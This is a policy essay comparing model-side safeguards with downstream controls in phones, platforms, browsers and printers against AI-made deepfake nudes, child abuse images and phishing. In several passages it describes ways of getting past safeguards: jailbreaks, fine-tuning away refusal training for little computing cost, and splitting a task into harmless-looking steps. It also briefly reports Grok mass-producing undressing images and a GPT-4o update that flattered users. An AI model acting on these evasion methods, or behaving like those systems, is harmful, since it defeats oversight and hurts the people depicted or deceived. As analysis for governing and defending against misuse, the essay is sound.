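# Enforcing AI content rules at printers, phones, browsers and platforms instead of at the model

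## Where a content rule can act between an AI model and its audience

Generative AI models produce text, pictures, sound and video. Laws and company policies forbid some of this output, including counterfeit banknotes, sexual images of children and, in a growing number of places, fake sexual images of real adults. The model's maker, or a company that runs the model for others, can enforce these content rules by trying to prevent the model from producing forbidden output. Measures of this kind are model-side safeguards. Someone else can also check the content after the model produces it, in the printer that would print it, the phone that would store it, the platform that would publish it or the browser that would show it. These machines and programs are output devices, and a check inside one of them is a downstream control. The model's maker need not run that check or even know about it.

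Downstream controls are older than generative AI. Some colour photocopiers will not copy banknotes, whether or not AI was used to make the original. Most downstream controls likewise apply to all content of a given kind, including AI-made content.

NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey by the US standards agency, divides the path of AI-made content into creation, publication and consumption, each controlled by different parties. What those parties can do depends a good deal on what they know, as the path of a single picture shows.

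### One picture, from request to browser

Suppose a man wants a fake nude picture of a woman he works with. He has one photograph of her, fully clothed, from her social media page. One is enough, as Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, concluded after collecting 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people from one board of the anonymous forum 4chan over 41 days. About 56% of the items showed people who were not celebrities. (The researchers used a program to tell celebrities from others, and it was right 88% of the time on a test sample, so the share is approximate.)

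A man who wants to use AI to undress a woman in a photograph first needs a tool, which he may find or use through app stores, search engines, advertising networks, payment firms and web hosts. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) sort the technologies behind such images into eleven categories, most of which are supporting services like these. They cite a 2026 count of 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress a person in a photograph. Both companies removed dozens after press coverage. An app store can examine an app and its advertising, but it never receives the woman's photograph or the man's request, so it has to accept or reject the tool as a whole. That decision is fairly easy for an app sold for undressing people and much harder for a general picture editor.

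If the man uses a hosted model, one that runs on a company's servers, the host knows more than anyone else on the path. It has his words, the photograph he uploaded, his account and the finished picture. It still cannot tell whether the woman agreed. Consent separates a lawful nude from an abusive one, and NIST points out that it does not usually show in the image. Some hosts ask the user about consent. SecurityBrief UK reported that OpenAI let users of its video generator Sora animate photographs of family and friends if they attested that those people had consented, and that OpenAI moderated the results more strictly. The host could not rely on an attestation from this man, because he would lie.

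A host can avoid the problem by refusing all sexual images. The security engineer Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, thinks hosts could largely do this with existing nudity detectors, but he considers it hard to allow some explicit pictures and refuse others that look the same. A host therefore has little excuse for not knowing when a model it runs produces sexual images in bulk. In late December 2025, the chatbot Grok fulfilled many requests to undress women in photographs and posted results directly in comment threads on X. Ding and colleagues cite a figure of more than 6,700 images an hour. The same corporate group controlled both Grok and X. In January it limited the chatbot on X to paying subscribers, but journalists found that free users could still reach the same model through other routes.

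The man might not use a host. He can run a downloaded model on his own computer, or post the photograph on a forum where a stranger will make the picture for him. Then no company sees the picture being made, and the next chance to stop it is when the file reaches his phone.

Software on the phone can examine the full picture, even if he is about to send it through an encrypted messaging service whose operator could not read it. Checking content on the user's device before it is sent or shown is called client-side scanning. Phones can already detect nudity, but their software has no record of the request that produced the picture and cannot identify the woman or determine what she agreed to. The same detector would be triggered by nude pictures that a couple willingly exchange. Blocking those pictures would be a false positive, which is lawful content that a control wrongly stops or labels.

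Next he posts the picture on a platform. The platform has the file, the account, the caption and the replies. It can also hear from the woman, who until now has had no part in this and probably did not know about it. US law relies on such reports. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove an intimate image, real or computer-generated, within 48 hours after someone reports it as non-consensual. This duty has applied since May 2026. Her report tells the platform that she did not consent, which neither the host nor the phone could determine from the pixels. But she has to find the picture before she can report it, and by then other people have seen it. Cui and colleagues observed that images of private individuals rarely left the thread where they first appeared, and that users also shared material through file-hosting sites and private chat groups. A duty on large public platforms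 therefore reaches only part of this traffic. The share of the relevant content or devices that a control reaches is its coverage.

The viewer's browser is the last point where a rule can act. It receives the file, the page's address and any information attached to the file, and it could warn the viewer that the picture is AI-made. According to Rescorla, no browser yet displays such information. A warning would do little to reduce the harm from this picture, because victims suffer humiliation whether or not the image carries a label, as NIST notes.

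The host may know how the picture was made, and the platform may learn that the woman objects. But nobody on the path knows both unless one company runs the host and the platform, or the two share what they know.

### Model-side safeguards, and models that have no host

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual safeguards at the model. Developers can filter the training data so that the model never learns the forbidden material, train the model to refuse certain requests, use separate programs to check its inputs and outputs, restrict who may have an account, and keep logs to find abuse later. The Forum writes about weapons and cyberattacks, but image companies use similar safeguards. OpenAI describes checks on both the prompt and the image for ChatGPT Images 2.5, and concedes that without safeguards the model's added realism could make sexual deepfakes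 of real people more convincing. For its video model Sora 2, OpenAI lists checks on prompts, frames of the finished video and audio transcripts.

Attackers can get past these safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put the success rate of skilled attackers at about half when they had ten attempts. That figure covers AI safeguards in general, not image generators specifically. When a safeguard fails, a host can at least repair the filter or close the account.

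Anyone can download, run and alter the files of an open-weight model, and whoever runs a copy can leave out the maker's filters and account checks. Refusal training comes with the files because it is part of the model's numerical weights, but further training can undo it, and Rescorla reports that altered versions of popular models are already widely available. The maker also cannot recall a model after releasing it, so old models stay in circulation even when later ones include safety improvements.

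*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes something close to a side-by-side comparison from 2022. OpenAI kept its image generator DALL-E 2 on its own servers, filtered prompts and outputs, and suspended suspicious users. Researchers still got some explicit pictures out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make sexual images of particular people. A few months later, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights, a licence and a filter that users could switch off. Its derivatives became, and remain, standard tools for that purpose. Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to attribute about 42% of the fully synthetic images in the 4chan material to the Stable Diffusion family, and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, another open-weight model. They left out partly altered photographs because the detector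 often classified them as real.

The maker of an open-weight model can make abuse harder before release, but it cannot enforce a rule on anyone afterwards. Stability AI removed adult content from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2.0. When Kamachee and colleagues searched a large model-sharing site for explicit images, they got 128 hits for that generation, compared with more than 179,000 for the previous one and at least 300,000 for the next. They acknowledge that changes in design and in users' tastes may explain some of the gap. The counts also show users moving to whichever model suits them, and a filtered model can later be trained on the kind of material that was removed.

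Better hosted models do not help much here, since open models are already good enough for this purpose. That leaves controls outside the model. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assesses twenty ways to govern AI systems in use and finds that retraining a model removes the controls inside it, while controls on external platforms can persist.

### How a downstream control recognises content, and what it does next

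A downstream control has to pick out the forbidden item from everything else that passes through the device. There are four ways to do this.

The simplest way to identify content is to look for a mark, a signal deliberately added so that machines can recognise it. Central banks want their notes recognised, so they print a pattern on them that many copiers detect. A mark hidden in the image, sound or text itself is called a watermark. Google's image generator adds one, called SynthID, to its pictures. Marks depend on the cooperation of whoever makes the content, and someone using a downloaded model has no reason to mark their pictures.

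Provenance data is a record of what made the content and how it was changed, attached to the file and usually digitally signed. Under the C2PA standard, for instance, a camera signs a photograph when taking it, and each editing program adds its own signed entry. The record is separate from the pixels, so a messaging app or social network can remove it when processing the file.

List matching compares content with a stored list of forbidden items. The list normally holds hashes, short fingerprints computed from each file, so that platforms can share it without sharing the pictures. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel does, while a perceptual hash stays roughly the same when someone compresses or recolours the picture, but occasionally produces false matches. PhotoDNA, which platforms use against images of child abuse, relies on perceptual hashes, and the service StopNCII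 lets adults submit fingerprints of their own intimate pictures. Here a person has already made the judgement about consent, so the software only has to find the picture again. List matching can't catch the fake of the man's colleague the first time he posts it, because it isn't on any list yet.

For new content, the remaining option is a classifier, a program that judges from an item's features whether it belongs to a forbidden class. The nudity detector on a phone is one example. A classifier needs no mark or list, but it misses some forbidden items and stops some lawful ones. If its operator sets it to catch more forbidden pictures, it will also stop more lawful ones. NIST mentions tests that hold false positives to a rate such as 0.01%. Even at that rate, a platform that checked 100 million lawful pictures a day would wrongly flag 10,000 of them.

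A control that recognises something can block it, as the photocopier does with a banknote, or label it and let it through, as LinkedIn does when it shows a picture's provenance data. It can also make a record for someone to act on later. For example, a US platform that finds a known image of child abuse reports it to the CyberTipline, a national clearing house. The harm from a mistake depends on the action taken. A wrong block stops somebody from getting a printout, and a wrong label makes a genuine photograph less credible, but a wrong report may bring an innocent person to the attention of the police.

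### Three views and five questions

People who accept most of the above still disagree about where the rule belongs. One view is that capable open-weight models can no longer be withdrawn, so enforcement should move to the places where people use AI output. Rescorla argues for something close to this, though he counts hosted AI services among the platforms that should act. Kamachee and colleagues are close to the opposing view, that developers and the sites that distribute models should be responsible for enforcement because they largely decide how easy abuse will be. A third view is that a general-purpose device should not refuse its owner's instructions, no matter what produced the content.

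They part on five questions:

1. Can a device recognise the forbidden content at all, and tell it from lawful content that looks similar?
2. Does circumvention, meaning that some people get content past the control or use a device without it, defeat the control or merely shrink its effect?
3. How much of the relevant content and how many of the relevant devices does the control reach?
4. What does it cost everyone else, in false positives, lost privacy and lost command of their own machines?
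5. Does a control further along relieve the model's maker of its duties, or come on top of them?

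## The case for acting where AI output is used

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse of AI belong outside the model. They reason that, with a few exceptions, nobody can tell whether a model's output is dangerous without knowing who will use it and for what. They write mostly about text, but their reasoning also applies to pictures.

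### Missing context

Their main example is phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to steal passwords or plant malicious software. In their own small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. Such an email might tell an employee that a deadline is close and ask her to open a link. Companies send harmless emails like this every day. The email is an attack only if the linked web page is malicious, and the attacker doesn't have to show the model that page. The model can therefore receive the same request from a criminal and from a marketing department, and it could be sure of never writing a phishing email only if it stopped writing emails altogether.

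A developer can still train the model to refuse requests that look suspicious, but the model will make mistakes in both directions. It will write emails for some phishers, because they ask for an ordinary business message, and it will refuse some office workers. Better training does not solve this, because the request does not show how the email will be used. Jailbreaking, in which a user words a prompt to get around the refusal training, is a separate weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers may be able to fix it, but a phisher who asks for an ordinary business message doesn't need a jailbreak.

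Other kinds of misuse follow the same pattern. When a student pastes in an equation, the model has no information on whether it is homework. A propagandist can have a model summarise real news stories accurately, then add misleading context by hand. This may be more effective than spreading false stories. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

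*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues against giving a model more context so that it can judge a user's intentions. The model would need extensive access to the user's personal information. This would break the security principle of least privilege, under which each program gets only the access it needs, and would create a new store of private data for thieves to target. The added context might not prevent misuse either, because an attacker can divide the job into steps that are not malicious alone, such as scanning social media profiles, picking targets and writing messages, and combine them only in the attacker's own program. The privacy objection also applies to some downstream controls, since a phone that inspects its owner's pictures needs access to private data too.

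Narayanan and Kapoor first listed non-consensual intimate images as an exception to their rule, a kind of content that a model should refuse to make. A reader pointed out that the model has no information about consent, so it can only refuse these images by refusing all intimate images. They corrected the essay and now call the case an excellent example of their argument. But they add that many developers do refuse all nudes, and that this is a worthwhile tradeoff, whereas refusing all emails would be hard to justify. A model-side safeguard can therefore be useful even when it lacks context, but it will be too broad, and how much that matters depends on how much people value the lawful content it blocks.

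### Where the missing facts turn up

If the information needed to apply a rule isn't available to the model, the rule should be enforced where that information is available. For phishing, that is on the victim's side. An email scanner receives the link and the attachment along with the text, and can compare the link with a list of known malicious addresses. If the email gets through, the browser can warn about the page, the operating system can block unauthorised access, and the employee's security training may help her recognise the attack. None of this depends on whether a person or a machine wrote the email. Defenders have spent decades improving these protections against human attackers, and Narayanan and Kapoor want to strengthen them against AI-assisted ones.

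With intimate images, the missing information is whether the person shown consented, and that person can supply it. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, on AI risk management, concludes that victims should ultimately set the standard for removal, because deepfake detectors cannot identify all the abusive material. The essay favours acting at several points at once and describes voluntary commitments that the Biden White House collected from companies. Payment firms promised to help detect and limit payments to businesses that produce or publish abusive intimate images. The code-hosting site GitHub promised to prohibit the sharing of software designed to make them, and Microsoft promised to test removing copies of victim-reported images from Bing's search results. Only Microsoft's measure examines the images themselves, while the others identify a business or a tool.

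### Rescorla's argument from open-weight models

Rescorla reaches a similar conclusion with an argument that would hold even if a model could recognise every forbidden request. Users can choose an open-weight model and remove its safeguards with little loss of ability. Developers may learn to make models that resist this, but that would not change the ones they have already released. Methods for removing safeguards also keep improving, so a model that seemed safe on release may not stay safe. Restricting downloads won't help much when capable models are already widely available, especially if only some countries restrict them. At best, Rescorla thinks, well-funded attackers will have to supply their own computers and accept results slightly worse than the best available. He concludes that policy has to manage the effects of misuse downstream.

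He uses "downstream" to mean much more than checks on content. He recommends restricting the ingredients for chemical and biological weapons and watching for attempts to buy them. He also recommends defending against cyberattacks by repairing the most important software, perhaps by having AI rewrite it in safer programming languages. The open-weight argument shows that protection has to come from something other than the model, but it gives no particular reason to put a filter in a printer or a phone.

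Rescorla doubts that anyone can stop forbidden content from spreading once it exists. Platforms already struggle to suppress real intimate images shared without consent, and he sees no reason fake ones should be easier to suppress. Mr. Deepfakes, a site devoted to non-consensual sexual images, closed in 2025 after press coverage and the passage of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. He cites research indicating that the activity moved to other sites without declining overall.

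Disinformation is even harder, because a fake photograph of a politician at a rally may contain nothing forbidden. The objection is only that somebody presents it as real. Programs that try to detect AI-made content have very high error rates, according to Rescorla, and people who want to evade a detector can study how it responds. He would rather help publishers prove that their material is genuine.

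Rescorla does expect enforcement by mainstream platforms and the large AI services to work, at least partly. They have their own reasons to keep such material out, and many already forbid more than the law does. Apple and Google, for instance, restrict pornographic apps in their stores, so people mostly watch pornography on the web. Rescorla predicts that mainstream services would similarly restrict AI-made explicit images fairly tightly, and that people who wanted legal material those services prohibit would go to specialised sites. Abusive images would become harder to make and share, and there could be significantly fewer of them. This claim is more modest than his conclusion about sophisticated users might suggest, and apps that undress people in photographs complicate it, because they let users do without technical skill what once required some.

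### From filters to resilience

By 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had made downstream defence part of a general policy of resilience. They take the term from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who define it as the capacity of a system to deal with harm. In practice it means preparing in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs. For AI this includes early warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and help for defenders who want to use AI.

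The opposite policy is nonproliferation, which tries to limit how many people have powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments could not enforce it for long, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, training costs keep falling, and criminals can ignore licences. They also consider it brittle, because a society that relies on a few companies to guard a few models will have neglected its later defences when a model leaks or a safeguard fails.

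Others have reached similar positions. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) contrasts the usual efforts to change how companies develop and release AI capabilities with efforts to help society adapt to them. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* compares building resilience to adding the successive layers of protection that made household electricity safe. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence and say it must become central. They expect AI to improve quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want more than alignment (training a model to behave as intended) and nonproliferation. They still include alignment in "a broad portfolio of defenses".

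Resilience of this kind favours some downstream controls more than others. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nonproliferation places control as high up as possible, with governments and model developers, while resilience usually places it as low as possible, with the organisations and individuals who use the technology. An email filter fits this account of resilience well, because the recipient or her employer runs it for protection. A printer that refuses its owner's file under a rule set by the manufacturer fits badly, because the owner has the printer but doesn't control the rule.

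The policy also assumes that defenders can keep up with attackers. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because defenders can search their own systems for flaws first. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) are less confident. They find it plausible that AI agents will upset the balance between attack and defence, and admit that they underestimated how quickly capabilities could improve in cybersecurity. Rescorla believes that attackers currently have the advantage. An email filter that has worked against the attackers of the past twenty years may therefore not work against future ones.

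### What the holders concede

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some output is wrong however it is used. Their two examples are AI-made sexual images of children and copyrighted text that a model has memorised, and they think it important that models refuse to produce the images. The Knight essay on risk management goes further and counts a fake intimate image of an identifiable person as a harm in itself. It considers model developers well placed to prevent this harm, though with help from victims' groups in defining what to prevent. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that where to enforce rules against such output should be decided case by case.

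Narayanan and Kapoor also see value in hosts reviewing requests after the fact. An account may have made hundreds of requests, which together reveal far more than any one of them, and an analyst can take time over the decision. If an attack has already happened, it is evidence of what the user intended. They would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. In 2024, though, they had no reliable evidence of how well such monitoring worked, because companies disclosed so little. Working with a larger group, they also judged that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws but substantially increased the risk of non-consensual intimate images.

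Narayanan and Kapoor's largest concession is that downstream defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society". A realistic photograph used to be fairly good evidence that something had happened. Now that anyone can generate one, everybody has to learn new ways of judging what they see online, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect dozens of adjustments of this kind. They believe developers should bear part of the burden, but that is a separate dispute.

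### What the argument needs

The full case for acting downstream rests on five premises:

1. Whether an output does harm usually depends on facts that are absent from both the request and the output.
2. Nobody can supply those facts to the model at an acceptable cost.
3. People who intend harm can get a capable model that nobody else controls.
4. At some later point, somebody has the missing facts or can limit the damage without them.
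5. The harmful output has to pass through that point.

The premises about missing facts support the conclusion that model-side safeguards will fall short. The availability of uncontrolled models independently supports the same conclusion. Neither argument shows that a downstream control will do better. Showing that requires the last two premises, which Narayanan and Kapoor establish for phishing but mostly assume elsewhere.

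Whether the deciding facts are missing often depends on the content, as they are for a phishing email but not for a sexual image of a young child. Whether a model or its host could obtain the missing facts is partly an empirical question. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that real-time assessment by AI was no match for patient human analysis, and researchers could test that again on today's much stronger models.

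The premise that people can turn to uncontrolled models already holds for fake nudes, but it is weaker for tasks that need the newest abilities. Rescorla estimates that the best Chinese models, which include the leading open-weight ones, have historically trailed the leaders by around six months to a year, although some recent ones compete with them on certain tasks. Safeguards on hosted models can at least delay misuse that depends on the newest abilities.

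The premise that whoever handles AI output downstream has the relevant facts fails for some of these devices. A phone with a nudity detector receives less of the relevant information than the model did, although an email scanner receives more. If missing context is a reason to distrust the model's refusals, it is an equally good reason to distrust the phone's.

Phishing also fits unusually well with the assumption that AI output must pass through the control. A phishing email has to get through a filter chosen by the victim's employer to reach the victim's inbox. But a man sharing a fake nude picture of a colleague can choose the phone, the forum and the file-hosting site, and his recipients want the picture.

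## The case for enforcing the rule at the model

Some critics of downstream controls want to prevent models from making fake nudes, because people can avoid devices that check for them. They would put the main duty on whoever builds or hosts the model, and they think this could still work when context is missing.

Cullen O'Keefe defended a modest version of this view in his May 2024 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, agreeing with several of their points and disputing others. His "boring bottom line" is that some safety measures make sense at the model, while others belong in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. He writes that finding the best place takes skill and care, and that blanket statements against either place do not help.

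The case for enforcing rules at the model requires only that some harms are best prevented there. It has to be made separately for each kind of content, because a good argument about phishing doesn't settle the question for pictures. Each case depends on whether the model or its host can recognise the forbidden output, and on how much damage would happen before anyone else could act.

### Content that does harm once it exists

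Sexual images of children are the clearest case for enforcing a rule at the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept. A request for a realistic one is unacceptable whatever the user plans to do with it, so the model can refuse without information about those plans.

Ó Ciardha and Buckley (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, describe how offenders use AI to make images of children whom nobody has previously abused, to make new images of known survivors, and to groom or extort children. Some of the harms they list can occur even if nobody shares the image. Making it may lead a person towards offending by lowering the barrier to a first step and dulling their reaction to more extreme material. A platform that blocks the upload would act too late to prevent these harms. They also caution against the claim that synthetic images could serve as harm reduction.

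The effect on the person who makes the image is the least certain part of this argument, and Ó Ciardha and Buckley say only that it may occur. Harm to the children shown is easier to establish, but much of it happens when somebody else sees the picture or uses it for blackmail. A downstream control could in principle prevent that part of the harm, but it would have to work in private chats as well as on public platforms, and one missed copy may be enough to hurt the child.

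Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that synthetic images may also hinder police investigations of real abuse. In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and works to remove them, identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of child sexual abuse, 14% more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026).

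The argument is weaker when content is harder to classify. Countries disagree about whether drawings of this kind are illegal, and for images of adults the answer depends on consent, so a host that refuses all nudes does so as a precaution.

### Fewer parties to bind

A rule for printers has to bind every manufacturer, and it does nothing about the printers already in people's homes. Training a capable general-purpose model from scratch is too expensive for most organisations, so a rule for model makers applies to far fewer of them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay on risk management is sceptical of rules centred on models, but it reports a related argument by Coglianese and Crum (2025), among others. They argue that only those who develop and use AI can realistically identify and reduce its risks, because governments lack the expertise and resources.

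The IWF wants to turn this into law. In *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels*, it says companies must ensure nobody can ever use their products to make indecent images of children, and asks the British government for a statutory duty of care on generative AI services. In its *AI CSAM Report 2026* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material), it also offers to help audit models independently, before and after launch. An auditor could plausibly examine a few dozen leading models, but not every combination of phone, browser and app.

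Testing whether a model can make abuse images is legally risky, because a tester who succeeds may have committed a crime. In November 2025 the UK government proposed rules to allow such tests.

Even among open-weight models, abuse is fairly concentrated. Cui and colleagues traced most of the videos in their 4chan material to a single family of models. The makers of the few most popular families could have had a large effect by acting differently.

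But the count of developers leaves out everyone who later modifies a model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe how open-weight models are modified and redistributed in many stages, often across borders, which makes it hard to say who is accountable. Users have already made thousands of versions of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Even if a government binds the company that trained the original model, it will struggle to find the people who modified it.

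### What a host can see and do

A host receives the user's request, which may state the name or age of the person in the picture. A program that checks only the finished picture would have to guess these. The host also has the account's earlier requests, including the ones it refused, while a printer receives a single file with no record of earlier attempts.

A host can also reverse a mistake. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated in April 2025. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from one site alone.

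*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), a legal analysis, also distinguishes between releasing only a model and offering it through an app. A provider that releases only a model has no control over what users generate and cannot store their requests or pictures. That limits what a law could reasonably require of the provider after release.

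Knowing the customer also partly answers the objection that the model lacks context. If a host has already verified that a user works in a hospital laboratory, it does not have to infer her intentions from one prompt. The Frontier Model Forum describes this kind of tiered access, which gives different users different abilities. However, honest users have to identify themselves, and the approach works better for specialist knowledge than for everyday writing such as business emails.

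### Safeguards that survive a download

All of this assumes that people use the model through a host. Once they can download it, they can undo its refusal training by fine-tuning it (training it further). Most attempts to make a finished model "unlearn" a subject have proved just as fragile.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of language models by filtering the training data. They focused on biology related to biological weapons and tested the models' knowledge of it with public exam questions, a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. One model got the full data. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of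 suspicious words. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, about 8.4% of all documents in the main phase of training. A milder version used a classifier in the final phase to keep flagged documents it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on weapons-related questions and about as well on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The models substantially resisted this attack throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which many companies do for legitimate reasons, did not restore the knowledge either.

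The researchers acknowledge several limits. Their models were small, handled only text and could not compete with other open models of their size. Multiple-choice questions are a rough measure of danger, and a more skilled attacker might achieve more than they did. A filtered model could still use forbidden information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. The researchers added a safeguard against this, but no defence they tried withstood a combined attack.

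O'Brien and colleagues also admit that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the safeguard would now take less than $100 of computing. This assumes the attacker already has suitable text, which O'Brien and colleagues expect to be the real obstacle. Producing the stand-in data and questions cost more than $200,000. The safeguard held up worse in specialised models. When Maiwald and colleagues filtered viral proteins out of the training data of protein models, fine-tuning restored the lost performance of even the largest for about $80.

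Newer methods make a removed subject even harder for a model to learn, at least in small models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. An unfiltered model could match their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, on medical text with about a 7,000th of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, it would need about a 30th. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered documents and also trained the model against medical text at regular intervals. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed about 2.1 million tokens of medical papers to bring the model to the level of an unfiltered one, over 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Those 2.1 million tokens are still only about a ten-thousandth of the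 model's original training text.

Filtering helps least with the content a printer or phone would have to catch. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can durably remove a model's knowledge of whole fields of science or engineering, but not simpler tendencies such as toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because technical facts are precise and come from a small share of the training documents, while a tendency doesn't depend on precise knowledge. If they are right, there is little reason to expect filtering to remove an image model's ability to draw naked people.

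The evidence on images is discouraging too. Child-safety organisations recommend keeping pictures of children out of training data that also contains adult sexual content, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have promised to follow their recommendations. Creţu and colleagues tested this on image generators, using pictures of children wearing glasses as a lawful substitute. The best automatic detector missed 6% of the children, which would leave millions in a data set of the usual size. Filtering gave limited protection to closed models, whose weights the maker keeps private, and none to open-weight models, which even perfect filtering would not have protected. The filtered models also got worse at harmless subjects, such as playgrounds.

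Supporters of model-side enforcement can answer that a developer should not release such a model openly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that some models might enable serious misuse if released with open weights, even with safeguards. Casper and colleagues discuss staged release, in which a developer offers limited access and watches for unexpected uses before deciding on wider release. Neither withholding a model nor staging its release affects the image generators already in circulation.

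### How far open models trail

The value of safeguards on hosted models depends partly on how long those models stay ahead of open-weight ones. The research group Epoch AI reports on its *Open-weight models* page that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Its estimate in October 2025 was about three months, so the gap has not been shrinking steadily.

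In cybersecurity the gap is somewhat longer. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute had measured a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The open model was also cheaper in one long simulated attack, which cost about $46 to run with the open GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5.

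AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models. A few months can matter a great deal for repairing software before attackers find the flaw, but much less for fake nudes, which today's open models can already make.

### What this view leaves to others

Few supporters of enforcing the rule at the model would rely on that alone. The Frontier Model Forum says developers should combine filtering with other measures and share information and defensive tools with governments and civil society. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the risk from an open-weight model depends partly on the resources and aims of people its developer does not control, so managing that risk may require measures outside the model. Casper and colleagues want better ways to trace where open models go and how people use them. These positions support monitoring, reporting and defence, which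 is much less than requiring printers or phones to reject their owners' files.

The IWF already does some of this downstream work. It and the helpline Childline run Report Remove, a service for children worried about sexual images of themselves. The latest figures, passed on in ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*, a notice from a local British body, show that the service received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. A safeguard at the model comes too late for these children, who need someone to find the copies and take them down.

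## The case against making general-purpose devices refuse their users

Some people would object to a printer or phone that rejects its owner's files even if there were no other way to enforce the rule. Their argument is older than today's image generators and grew out of the fight over digital rights management (DRM), technology that limits what people can do with copyrighted material on their own devices. The novelist and campaigner Cory Doctorow (2011) gave the fullest early version in *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk at a hackers' congress.

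The argument concerns machines in people's possession, such as printers, phones, and personal computers and the browsers on them. A publishing platform or the host of an AI model can refuse a request without controlling anyone else's machine.

### From a forbidden file to a locked machine

Doctorow thinks lawmakers go wrong when they treat a computer as a specialised machine that can lose a feature and stay useful. They usually judge a rule by asking whether it will work and what else it will affect. Nobody proposes redesigning the wheel to stop bank robbers from driving away, because nobody knows how to make a wheel that is useless only to robbers. A ban on hands-free phones in cars is more reasonable, because a car without one is still a car. Lawmakers have learned from such cases that they can remove a feature from a complicated, specialised machine. A spreadsheet looks like a feature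 of a computer, but a computer is a machine for running any program, which makes it more like the wheel.

Doctorow predicted that one industry after another would ask for a computer that runs "all the programs, except the ones that scare and anger us". Nobody knows how to build one, so a manufacturer can only build an ordinary computer and add software that watches the owner's commands and cancels the forbidden ones. *How Laws Restricting Tech Actually Expose Us to Greater Harm* (Doctorow, 2014) calls this software spyware, and its examples include image scanners that refuse to process banknotes.

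Making a printer reject certain files against its owner's wishes also requires restricting which programs it can run, even though the rule covers only files. The check is itself a program, and the owner of a general-purpose machine can remove it or install other software that lacks it unless the manufacturer prevents this.

A 3D printer builds an object in layers by following a long list of movements, which a program called a slicer prepares on the owner's computer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, explains that many printers have too little computing power to work out from those movements what the object is, so any check for prohibited objects has to run elsewhere. The owner could send every file to a company's servers, which would reduce privacy and delay printing. Or the manufacturer could put the check in its own slicer and make the printer accept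 only files with that slicer's digital signature, which would shut out independent slicers. EFF recalls that when an update from the manufacturer Bambu Lab made independent slicers harder to use, customers protested until the company made some allowance for them.

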